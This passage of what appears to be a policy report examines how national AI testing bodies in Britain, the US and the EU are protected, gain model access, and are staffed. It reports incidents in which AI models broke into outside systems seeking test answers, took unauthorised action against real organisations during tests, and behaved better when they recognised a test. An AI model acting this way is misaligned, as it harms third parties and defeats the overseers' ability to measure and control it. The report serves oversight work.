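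In the letter, the institute also acknowledges how much it doesn't know. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and models still can't interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Much of the evidence is the companies' own estimates. When Burnham quoted the letter to MPs, he kept the main caveat, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". Politicians who want a dramatic finding often drop such caveats, so this is slight evidence that nobody had altered the institute's advice.

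The letter's influence on Burnham is harder to judge. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But a cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he thought AI tools had probably been involved. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited both the attack and the letter. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and 10 Downing Street mentions conversations with the institute around the same time, so the letter may mostly have repeated what he had already heard.

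Unlike the British codebreakers who wrote to Churchill in 1941, the directors did not have to bypass anyone. But no law would have stopped a prime minister who disliked the message from ignoring the letter.

The institute has been less attentive to Parliament than to ministers. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The delay may have had an innocent explanation, such as the summer recess, but a unit in a ministry naturally puts ministers first. The institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) in October, within three weeks of a speech by Burnham at the United Nations. The paper explains how the institute will help carry out his promise of new standards.

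Both countries' testers therefore depend on what their leaders want. Burnham wants international limits on AI, while Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Being close to Burnham helped the British institute in November 2026 because he wanted to hear from it.

### Legal and financial protections

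Establishing a body by statute protects its existence, because closing it would normally take another act of Parliament, with a debate and a vote. A statute can also fix the body's purpose, so that a secretary of state can't change it in a speech. But this also makes the purpose harder to change when there is good reason to. If Parliament had defined the institute's subject in 2023, ministers might have needed new legislation before the institute could work on some of the risks it now considers important. A sensible act would define the purpose broadly and leave the research programme to the director.

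At the end of 2026, AISI still did not have its promised statute. Even a statute offers only limited protection, because a government can take away a body's staff and money without abolishing it.

A fixed term for the head helps if it outlasts an election and the law limits the reasons for dismissal. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, serves for ten years and can't be removed without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The FBI's director also has a ten-year term, but the president can end it at any time, as Trump did with James Comey in 2017. A term like the FBI director's wouldn't have prevented Burns's removal, but it might have made it more embarrassing, since the White House would have had to explain why it was ending a ten-year appointment in its first week.

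Limits on dismissal are harder to secure in the United States than in Britain. In 1935 the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could stop presidents from dismissing Federal Trade Commission members except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Many later commissions rely on that ruling. But in *Seila Law* (2020) the Court struck down the same protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, mainly because a single director held all its power. An AI regulator with one head and the power to punish companies would be vulnerable for the same reason.

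*Trump v. Slaughter* challenged the 1935 ruling itself. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of any of the three faults. She sued, and that September the Supreme Court allowed him to keep her out of office while it considered the case. At the hearing in December, most of the conservative justices seemed to favour the president. His lawyers argued that the Constitution gives him control over everyone who exercises executive power. Under that theory, Congress could still create an AI commission, fund it and require it to publish reports, but it couldn't prevent the president from dismissing the commissioners.

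Removal protection is therefore a poor basis for an American AI commission's independence. Even a commissioner with a good legal case could spend much of her term waiting for the courts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statute lists the same three grounds for removal, but Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The head of a testing body might be easier to protect from dismissal, because she would have no power over anyone outside it and would answer to a department. But she would have less protection from lesser forms of pressure, such as a request to delay a report.

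A duty to publish deals with that kind of pressure more directly. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has to publish at least two economic forecasts a year, and the law leaves their contents to the office. A chancellor can dislike a forecast but can't quietly skip it. The specimen mandate could include a similar duty:

> The institute publishes its findings on each frontier model within 60 days of the model's release. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, but it tells a committee of Parliament what it has left out and why.

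Under a rule like this, each missing report would have been a breach on a known date, and Congress wouldn't have had to ask in August why the American centre had stopped publishing. Officials could still comply by publishing very little, so the committee needs to see what they left out. Developers might also share less if they knew a report would follow. On balance, this looks like the best value of the protections, since it costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on how a court reads the Constitution.

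A separate budget line makes cuts visible. When a testing body's money is part of a larger budget, a department can move some of it elsewhere unannounced. The British Budget of 2026, for example, allocated £500m to a bundle that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and nobody could tell from that total how much would go to the testers. The Treasury's promise of £120m for AISI is much easier to check. A line that covers several years is better still, because a director can't offer people secure jobs with funding that may not be renewed the next year.

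Charging developers fees would make the body less dependent on annual budgets. Many regulators already raise money this way. Financial firms fund Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and nuclear operators cover most of the cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If six frontier developers split AISI's £60m a year equally, each would pay £10m, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

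With so few payers, though, managers would know that driving one developer out of the country would cut the agency's income by a sixth. Drug companies' fees have had a subtler effect at the US Food and Drug Administration. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review new drugs. An AI regulator could avoid some of this pressure if a statute set the fees by a formula and the finance ministry made up any shortfall.

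Fees would also be hard to combine with voluntary testing. A developer that voluntarily gives AISI access to a model is unlikely to keep doing so if it is billed, so Parliament would first have to make payment compulsory. New York may be an easier place to start charging fees. Its RAISE Act, a state law on frontier model safety, puts an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long charged banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

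## Giving the body access to models and company records

An institute can't publish findings on a model that the developer never gave it access to. Frontier models run on computers that their developers own or rent, and outsiders normally use them only through an app or a programming interface, with the developer's safeguards in place. A testing body's findings therefore depend heavily on what the developer chooses or is required to share.

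### What examiners need to see

Examiners need access to the model before release, while the developer can still fix any problems they find. They also need a version close to the final one, because if the developer retrains the model in the last two weeks before release, the test results will be for a version that is never released.

Testers also need a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. They need to know because someone may later find a way past the refusal, or steal the model and remove its safeguards. Comparing the two versions shows how dangerous the model is and how much the safeguards reduce that danger.

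A model's reasoning records help explain what it did. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. The full record may show that a model recognised a test and behaved better because of it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was looking for test answers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An investigator with only the network logs might have mistaken the break-in for ordinary theft. The records aren't fully reliable, since a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer.

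Examiners can avoid repeating work if they have the developer's own test results, provided these include the failures and the number of attempts. One successful attack in 50 tries and 100 in 5,000 both give a 2% success rate, but the second estimate is far more certain.

Examiners also need to see models that a company uses only internally, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. The Hugging Face break-in began in a company's own testing. So did three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models got into real organisations' systems because someone had left a supposedly isolated test environment connected to the internet. If a body first sees a model shortly before release, accidents like these may already have happened.

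Finally, examiners need incident reports directly from companies. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report, Gao (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Reporting is still voluntary for American developers. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants compulsory reporting, with powers to investigate.

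### British access by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It asks for a model, and the developer decides which version to provide, when, and for how long. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff, and it recently signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

The best-documented case of late access also involved Google DeepMind. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave AISI the model only afterwards. In August, a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". The reply was true but didn't address the complaint, which was about timing.

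Much of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google had promised a detailed technical report once the final version was fully available, and seems to have published one in late June. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, whatever the company called that stage. OpenAI used a different gap in a similar promise, publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it argued, the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported.

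AISI had no power to compel Google, so it could do very little. It could have announced that it was still waiting, but embarrassing a developer may lead to an even longer wait for the next model. About five months after the release, the lawmakers complained publicly.

### Executive Order 14409

The American centre started with similar agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

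On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which added a second route, run mainly by security agencies. The Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA) together build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which contains NIST, is only consulted.

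The NSA's director then consults CISA and White House officials and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer can ask for that decision while still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

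The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days also complies. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, so in practice officials may have more time before the public does. But the assessment covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. Her objection is mostly right. The director formally shares responsibility for the standard with two other people, but the Treasury is unlikely to overrule the NSA on how to measure hacking.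 If the tests miss a kind of attack, the same agency will use them to conclude that the model is harmless.

A developer that disagrees has few options. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government only has to share results "as appropriate", faces no deadline for responding, and has published no definition that a company could use to contest a designation.

The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have imposed it without statutory authority. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The evidence comes from the period when officials were still writing the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models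 under an export control order and a two-week restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

If so, the largest American developers now face something close to compulsion, without the deadlines and appeals a statute would normally include. The NSA wants to go even further. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

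### The EU's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office exercises the Commission's enforcement powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests sent from August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None reported |
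| 93 | Require fixes, or take a model off the market | None reported |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None reported |

The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

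The AI Office normally starts by asking the provider questions. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model, and if it finds a problem, it can require changes. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first questions to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

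One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This choice of companies suggests that the Commission was initially more lenient with those that cooperated.

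The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Requests to model providers are made under Article 91 and include a warning of fines for incorrect or incomplete information. If a provider doesn't reply, the Commission may have to show that it is willing to use its other powers.

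The AI Office has also opened channels that don't depend on the provider's honesty. Engineers and contractors can report a problem anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article 89 if they think the provider has broken the rules. The inbox is especially useful for internal models, because employees may be the only people who know what happened.

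### How the EU waited for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission asked for access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI offered the AI Office its own cyber model. A Commission spokesman said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

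Anthropic changed its position before then. In June it offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides began discussing secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US government then restricted exports of the model. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

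By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that nobody had said which configuration of Mythos the agency had received. If that configuration was restricted, ENISA may have learned more about Anthropic's safeguards than about the model.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, objects that the EU must ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. Since August, the AI Office has been able to respond to a refusal by demanding access under Article 92 and then fining the company. But those powers would have done little about the delay in July, when the obstacle was the American government. Fining a company for obeying its own country's export law would start a trade dispute and probably wouldn't get the AI Office access to the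 model.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

The Mythos case is fairly good evidence for voluntary access. AISI, which can't compel companies to give it access, had found weaknesses in Mythos months before ENISA had access to the model. Voluntary testing also needs no legislation, and the candour it encourages saves testers a lot of time.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because Europe's powers hadn't taken effect when Anthropic turned the Commission down. Anthropic made its offer two months before they took effect, and the approaching deadline may have encouraged it. OpenAI's earlier offer also suggests that the prospect of compulsion doesn't stop a company from cooperating.

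A more basic weakness of voluntary access is that the developers most likely to refuse are also the ones a government most needs to examine. Voluntary access can also fail when the developer is willing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models.

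Short testing periods are a problem under either arrangement. Suppose testers get a model for ten days. They spend two days getting it to run properly and find a serious flaw on the sixth. The developer delivers a fix on the ninth, leaving one day to check whether it works and whether it has broken anything else. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the American order, including a review too short to find the risks. A statute could set a minimum period, but a voluntary agreement can do so only if the developer agrees.

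The best arrangement is probably voluntary cooperation with compulsory powers in reserve. Testers and developers would agree on the details, and a regulator could demand the model and the records if a developer refused or kept missing deadlines. It seems worth losing some candour to be able to examine a developer that doesn't want to cooperate.

### What secrecy costs

American officials finished their testing framework by the beginning of August 2026 and decided not to publish it. Companies don't have to release the results of a review or even admit to taking part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check whether it was. CAISSI's reports had also stopped by then.

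Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the result as "very partly" revealing.

The secrecy is unfair to smaller developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A company that hasn't read the criteria can't tell whether the framework will cover its next model, or plan the release around a review.

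Secrecy also makes the government's decisions harder to trust. Critics can suspect favouritism when officials clear a model, and developers can suspect a grudge when officials block theirs. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that when a model fails in use, the business that installed it can't tell whether the reviewers missed a flaw or its own staff made a mistake.

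There are good security reasons to hide some of this. A detailed hacking test could serve as a manual for attackers. Developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to answer them, and NIST withholds the data in one of its testing programmes from developers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also argues that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of new methods of attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

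None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the definition of a covered model. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number, and a published threshold would tempt some developers to stop just below it. But officials could publish a rough screen, such as training compute together with a score on a public test, and keep the detailed tests secret. Companies would then know when to contact officials, and Congress would know which models should have had a review.

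### Minimum terms for an access agreement

An agreement between a testing body and a developer should contain at least these terms:

- It covers every model that the developer offers to anyone outside the company, including previews, and every more capable model that its staff use internally.
- Testing lasts at least 30 days before the first outside use. The clock starts when the testers have a working model, and the developer allows extra time after a major change.
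- The developer supplies the model with and without safeguards, the full reasoning records, and its own test results, including failures. It doesn't train the model on the testers' questions.
- The developer reports a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.
- The testing body protects the model and the company's secrets, limits access to named staff, and uses what it learns only for safety work. A government store of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.
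- The developer may correct errors of fact in a report and ask the body to remove trade secrets, but it can't veto the findings.
- The body may share findings with named allied governments, and the agreement says in advance what they may see.
- The body publishes the date on which it asked for each model, the date on which it got it and the date of release. It also publishes any refusal.
- Either side may end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but not for a model already under test.

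## Working out which skills and how many people are needed

Under an access agreement, a testing body gets a working model for perhaps 30 days. It should work out which skills it needs from the tasks its staff must do in that time, and how many people it needs from how often they must do them. A government that starts from the headcount it can afford may end up with 50 good programmers and no one with experience growing viruses.

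### One evaluation, from request to report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't publish its full methods because the work is sensitive, so the order of steps below is a reconstruction. The jobs come from AISI's adverts and research.

Suppose a developer offers AISI a new model a month before release, and ministers want to know whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A programme manager first turns this broad question into narrower ones that staff can test, such as whether the model can get a biology graduate past a failed laboratory step when a search engine can't. AISI has advertised for someone to do this in chemistry and biology, and to handle technical contacts with other departments.

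Researchers and specialists then design the tests together. AISI's chemical and biological team includes machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists. A virologist knows where an amateur would probably go wrong. A researcher turns that into a task for the model, and a behavioural scientist plans how to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. According to *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, an AISI recruitment page, the team also studies realistic pathways to harm, which should keep it from spending weeks on impractical recipes.

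Cyber specialists build practice targets and judge how hard each one is, which is difficult without having done the work. AISI grades its tasks at four levels, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task suits someone with less than a year's experience, while an expert-level one typically requires ten years or more. These specialists are also useful beyond hacking tests because, according to AISI's job advert *Cyber Security researcher*, hacking is often a necessary step in other scenarios, such as a model escaping its developer's control. AISI has a joint team for cyber and autonomous systems.

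Engineers get the model running, connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and fix the test software when it breaks. AISI's engineers also add features to Inspect, its evaluation software, and host open-weight models. Mistakes at this stage can ruin a result. For example, if a tool returns an error every time the model calls it, the model will look incapable. Early on, AISI planned to put research engineers in every research team, according to a recruitment notice from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

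Security staff have to be in place before the first test starts, to prevent theft of the unreleased model and to stop it from harming people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the safety filters. Without a security team, AISI might not have learned about the agents' actions until the victims reported them.

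A red team plays the part of an attacker and tries to get past a developer's safeguards. AISI's red team looks for new kinds of attack and writes software to automate them, according to *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The team tests models before and after release.

Statisticians work out how much the test results prove. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that rate would fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries. After 50 straight failures, the limit falls to about 6%. Testers often use another model to mark long answers, because thousands of them are too many to mark by hand, and AISI has developed a method for checking how reliable such markers are. It also uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which combines results from related tasks to give a firmer estimate from a few attempts at each.

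Finally, somebody has to write a two-page brief telling a minister what the model can do, how sure the testers are, and what she can decide. This takes both an understanding of the tests and writing skill, because without them the brief may leave out the uncertainty or make the answer hard to find. AISI expects its chemical and biological team to turn findings into recommendations for governments and companies, so the scientists there share this job.

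### What a regulator needs as well

Testers only have to find out what a model does, but a regulator also has to show that a company broke a rule and reach a decision that would be upheld on appeal.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call for about 40 contract posts in 2027, illustrates the extra skills well. The four profiles are technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists fall into ten groups. Several match jobs at AISI, such as safety testers, security specialists and experts in biological or cyber risks. Others fit a regulator better, such as auditors who check a company's practices against the law.

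Suppose the AI Office suspects a company of understating its model's hacking ability. A technology specialist reads the company's test results and works out what is missing. A legal officer decides which article of the AI Act applies and words the demand for documents so the company can't evade it. An operations specialist, whose job is close to a case manager's, logs the replies and notices when one is late. A paralegal keeps the file in a form a court would accept. The Commission wants these staff to work in mixed case teams, sometimes with investigators from member states.

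The technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals in the call share the investigative work, though none has the title of investigator. The lawyers need hands-on experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations. None of the profiles mentions interviewing witnesses or recovering deleted records, and a regulator would need people who can do both after an incident that a company had tried to hide.

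The Commission also says little about economists, mentioning the economics of AI only in the tenth technical group, alongside forecasting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists economists among the office's existing staff, so the Commission may think it has enough already. A regulator needs economists to estimate how much a company gained by breaking a rule, because a company can treat a fine smaller than the gain as a business expense. They can also check a company's claim that a safety measure would cost too much, or estimate how withdrawing a model would affect the businesses that rely on it.

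Case teams use up staff quickly. If the AI Office assigned a standing team of two technologists, a lawyer and a case manager to each of ten large developers, it would need 40 people, about as many as its whole safety unit has. None of them would have time to run many tests.

### Which tests a government should run itself

A government needs fewer staff if it leaves some testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out which tests of advanced AI public bodies should run. The cases range from aircraft certification to company accounts.

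They start with how critical an audit is, which is greater if a failure could badly harm people outside the company, if experts are unsure about the risks, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information. Critical audits should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints.

The next step is to consider efficiency. Private firms can expand faster than governments, so they suit large volumes of routine checks. American officials can't examine every radio device that goes on sale, for example, so private auditors examine them and officials check the auditors. The last step is to match each audit to the kind of auditor with the right independence, staff and access.

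Under this method, government keeps the AI tests that concern national security, need deep access to the model, and produce information that would help an attacker. Private auditors could review how a company manages risk, do most security audits and run standard benchmarks, with a public body overseeing them.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how existing regimes divide the work and don't measure whether the division is effective. Some of their measures are also crude, such as judging how uncertain an industry's risks are partly from the number of pages of international standards. Their conclusion is still sensible for hacking and biology tests. It is weaker for security audits, even though they make an exception for the most sensitive ones, because anyone who audits how a frontier developer guards its model also learns how to steal it.

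### Sizing from the top down

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many auditing staff a public body would need. For each American industry, they divided the number of government auditing staff by the industry's revenue. They then multiplied this ratio by $25bn, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. The last column of the table applies the same ratios to an assumed industry size of $100bn.

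| Industry | Government staff who audit | Technical share | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Scaled to $25bn | Scaled to $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | About 40 | 40–60% | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | About 6,700 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 70–90% | 29 | 600–900 | About 2,900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 70–90% | 6.5 | 100–200 | About 650 |

They cautiously conclude from these cases that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI proves as critical as nuclear power or aviation.

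The staff numbers are rough. Stein and colleagues assumed that the aviation regulator divides its staff equally among its duties, and they based the medical device estimates on the share of senior managers in the relevant office.

The nuclear row has two worse problems. Stein and colleagues count 36 staff and $0.36bn in revenue, which gives 100 staff per $1bn, not the 67 they print. Correcting this raises the estimate for AI to 2,500 staff at their original revenue figure of $25bn. They also used what American nuclear plants spend on cyber security as revenue, whereas for aviation and medical devices they used sales of the industry's main product. Nuclear plants sell electricity worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Dividing 36 by that figure would give one or two staff per $1bn and probably fewer than 50 for AI, which could turn the table's highest estimate into its lowest.

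Updating the $25bn to 2026 raises the same difficulty. The figure is a Statista market forecast for generative AI in North America, which Stein and colleagues use for the United States alone. It presumably includes many companies that don't build frontier models. The revenue figures that developers give to investors and the press usually cover customers worldwide, and are often a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Replacing the forecast with the developers' total would show rapid growth, but some of it would come from the change in definition.

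Without a comparable figure for 2026, the $100bn column can only show how sensitive the method is to revenue. The estimates quadruple because the method assumes that staff should grow in line with revenue. That assumption is doubtful, since a developer can double its sales of the same model without giving testers more models to test. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that the industry's size may not match the demand for audits.

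### Sizing from the bottom up

The alternative is to count models and the work each one needs. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues asked 11 people with AI auditing experience, from companies, regulators, universities and non-profits, how many staff each kind of test would take within one to three years (roughly 2025 to 2027) if the risks proved serious.

Four demanding tests account for most of the work: attacks by outside experts, attempts to get the model's best performance with extra tools, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Estimates for each range from 10 to 100 people working for a month. Documentation, benchmarks, judging the evidence and project management take much less work.

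The calculation needs five assumptions:

- **Eleven models a year.** In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the data on cyber tasks come from 11 frontier models released between April 2025 and April 2026. AISI's total of more than 30 models tested since late 2023 suggests a similar rate.
- **Between 187 and 1,716 person-weeks per model.** These are the sums of the low and high estimates for every part of a model evaluation. They leave out audits of the company's governance, data and security.
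- **Four working weeks in a month.** This converts the experts' answers into weeks.
- **Forty-four working weeks in a year.** This allows for holidays and illness.
- **Half of staff time on new models.** The rest goes on research, building tools, repeat tests and advice. This is a guess, and a real institute could replace it with its own records.

At the low end, 11 models need 2,057 person-weeks a year. Each employee supplies 22 person-weeks a year, so the institute needs about 94 people. The high-end estimate is 858 people.

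| What the institute tests | Person-weeks per model | Technical staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 187–1,716 | 94–858 |
| Everything except studies of users and society | 107–916 | 54–458 |

The true range is probably narrower, because the tests are unlikely to all take the most time, or all take the least, in the same year. But annual averages don't show how many people are needed in busy periods. In April 2026, two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the AI Security Institute had recorded. If two models arrive together and the institute has four weeks to test both, it would need 94 people working only on those tests, even by the low estimate.

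AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is towards the bottom of the range for testing everything. The American centre and the AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 people or fewer, are below even the narrower range. They must test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or rely on other people's results.

Two other figures suggest that the low end isn't excessive. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, METR, a non-profit that tests almost exclusively for risks from AI agents, employs 30 people. They also report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. Those experts had an interest in seeing their code enforced, but they knew in detail what enforcing it would involve.

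The bottom-up method deserves more trust because, although its range is wide, a manager can see which assumption causes this and fix it. The four demanding tests make up at least 85% of the total, so six months of timesheets for those tests would narrow the range considerably. Timesheets can't improve an estimate based on comparisons with aeroplanes or pacemakers, because they wouldn't show which of the two AI is more like. For a new national testing body, about 100 technical staff looks like a reasonable start, with more to follow if the timesheets show that the tests take longer than the low estimates. A regulator would also need case teams.

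### What computing power can replace

Testers pay for much of their computing power by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. An agent uses tokens as it reads, reasons and acts, and testers normally stop it at a set limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported on 3 July that AISI had found a serious problem with low token limits.

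AISI measured the longest cyber tasks, in terms of a skilled person's time, that the best models could complete at least 80% of the time. The limit was roughly two hours when models could use 2.5m tokens per task, and about 14 hours when they could use 50m. An official who saw only the test with the lower token limit would greatly underestimate what the models could do. One of AISI's practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30m tokens.

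Low token limits also make the models' progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50m tokens than at 2.5m. In another study, of simulated network attacks, the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit from 10m to 100m tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. An attacker could therefore get the same improvement by paying for more tokens.

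The finding doesn't apply everywhere. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical tests, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

Longer tests are still cheap compared with staff. At a limit of 50m tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that average, ten attempts at each of the 78 cyber tasks in AISI's July analysis would cost about $7,800 for one model and $86,000 for 11, which is less than the annual pay of one senior specialist at AISI.

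That will change as the tasks get longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that takes a person a week. At about the per-token price of the most expensive attempts, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost around $1,200, and 780 of them would cost more than $900,000 for a single model. Prices per token may fall, but the tests will also have to get harder as the models improve.

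Computing power can replace some staff time. Software can run thousands of attacks overnight, and a model can mark the answers. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

But more computing power also creates work. Engineers have to keep a test environment stable through much longer runs. Someone has to read enough of the records to learn why the model succeeded or failed, and a statistician has to judge whether its score has stopped rising. Computing power also can't replace a virologist, because repeating a badly designed biology test makes the result more precise without making the test measure the right thing.

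The AI Office may be short of both. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. The office could rent from a commercial cloud company instead, but that could be risky when tests involve sensitive data or an unreleased model.

### Signs of a missing skill

A body that lacks a skill rarely notices the gap directly, because it has nobody who would spot the resulting mistakes. Managers have to look for indirect signs, and those listed below are judgements about what they would probably see.

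| Missing skill | Likely signs |
|---|---|
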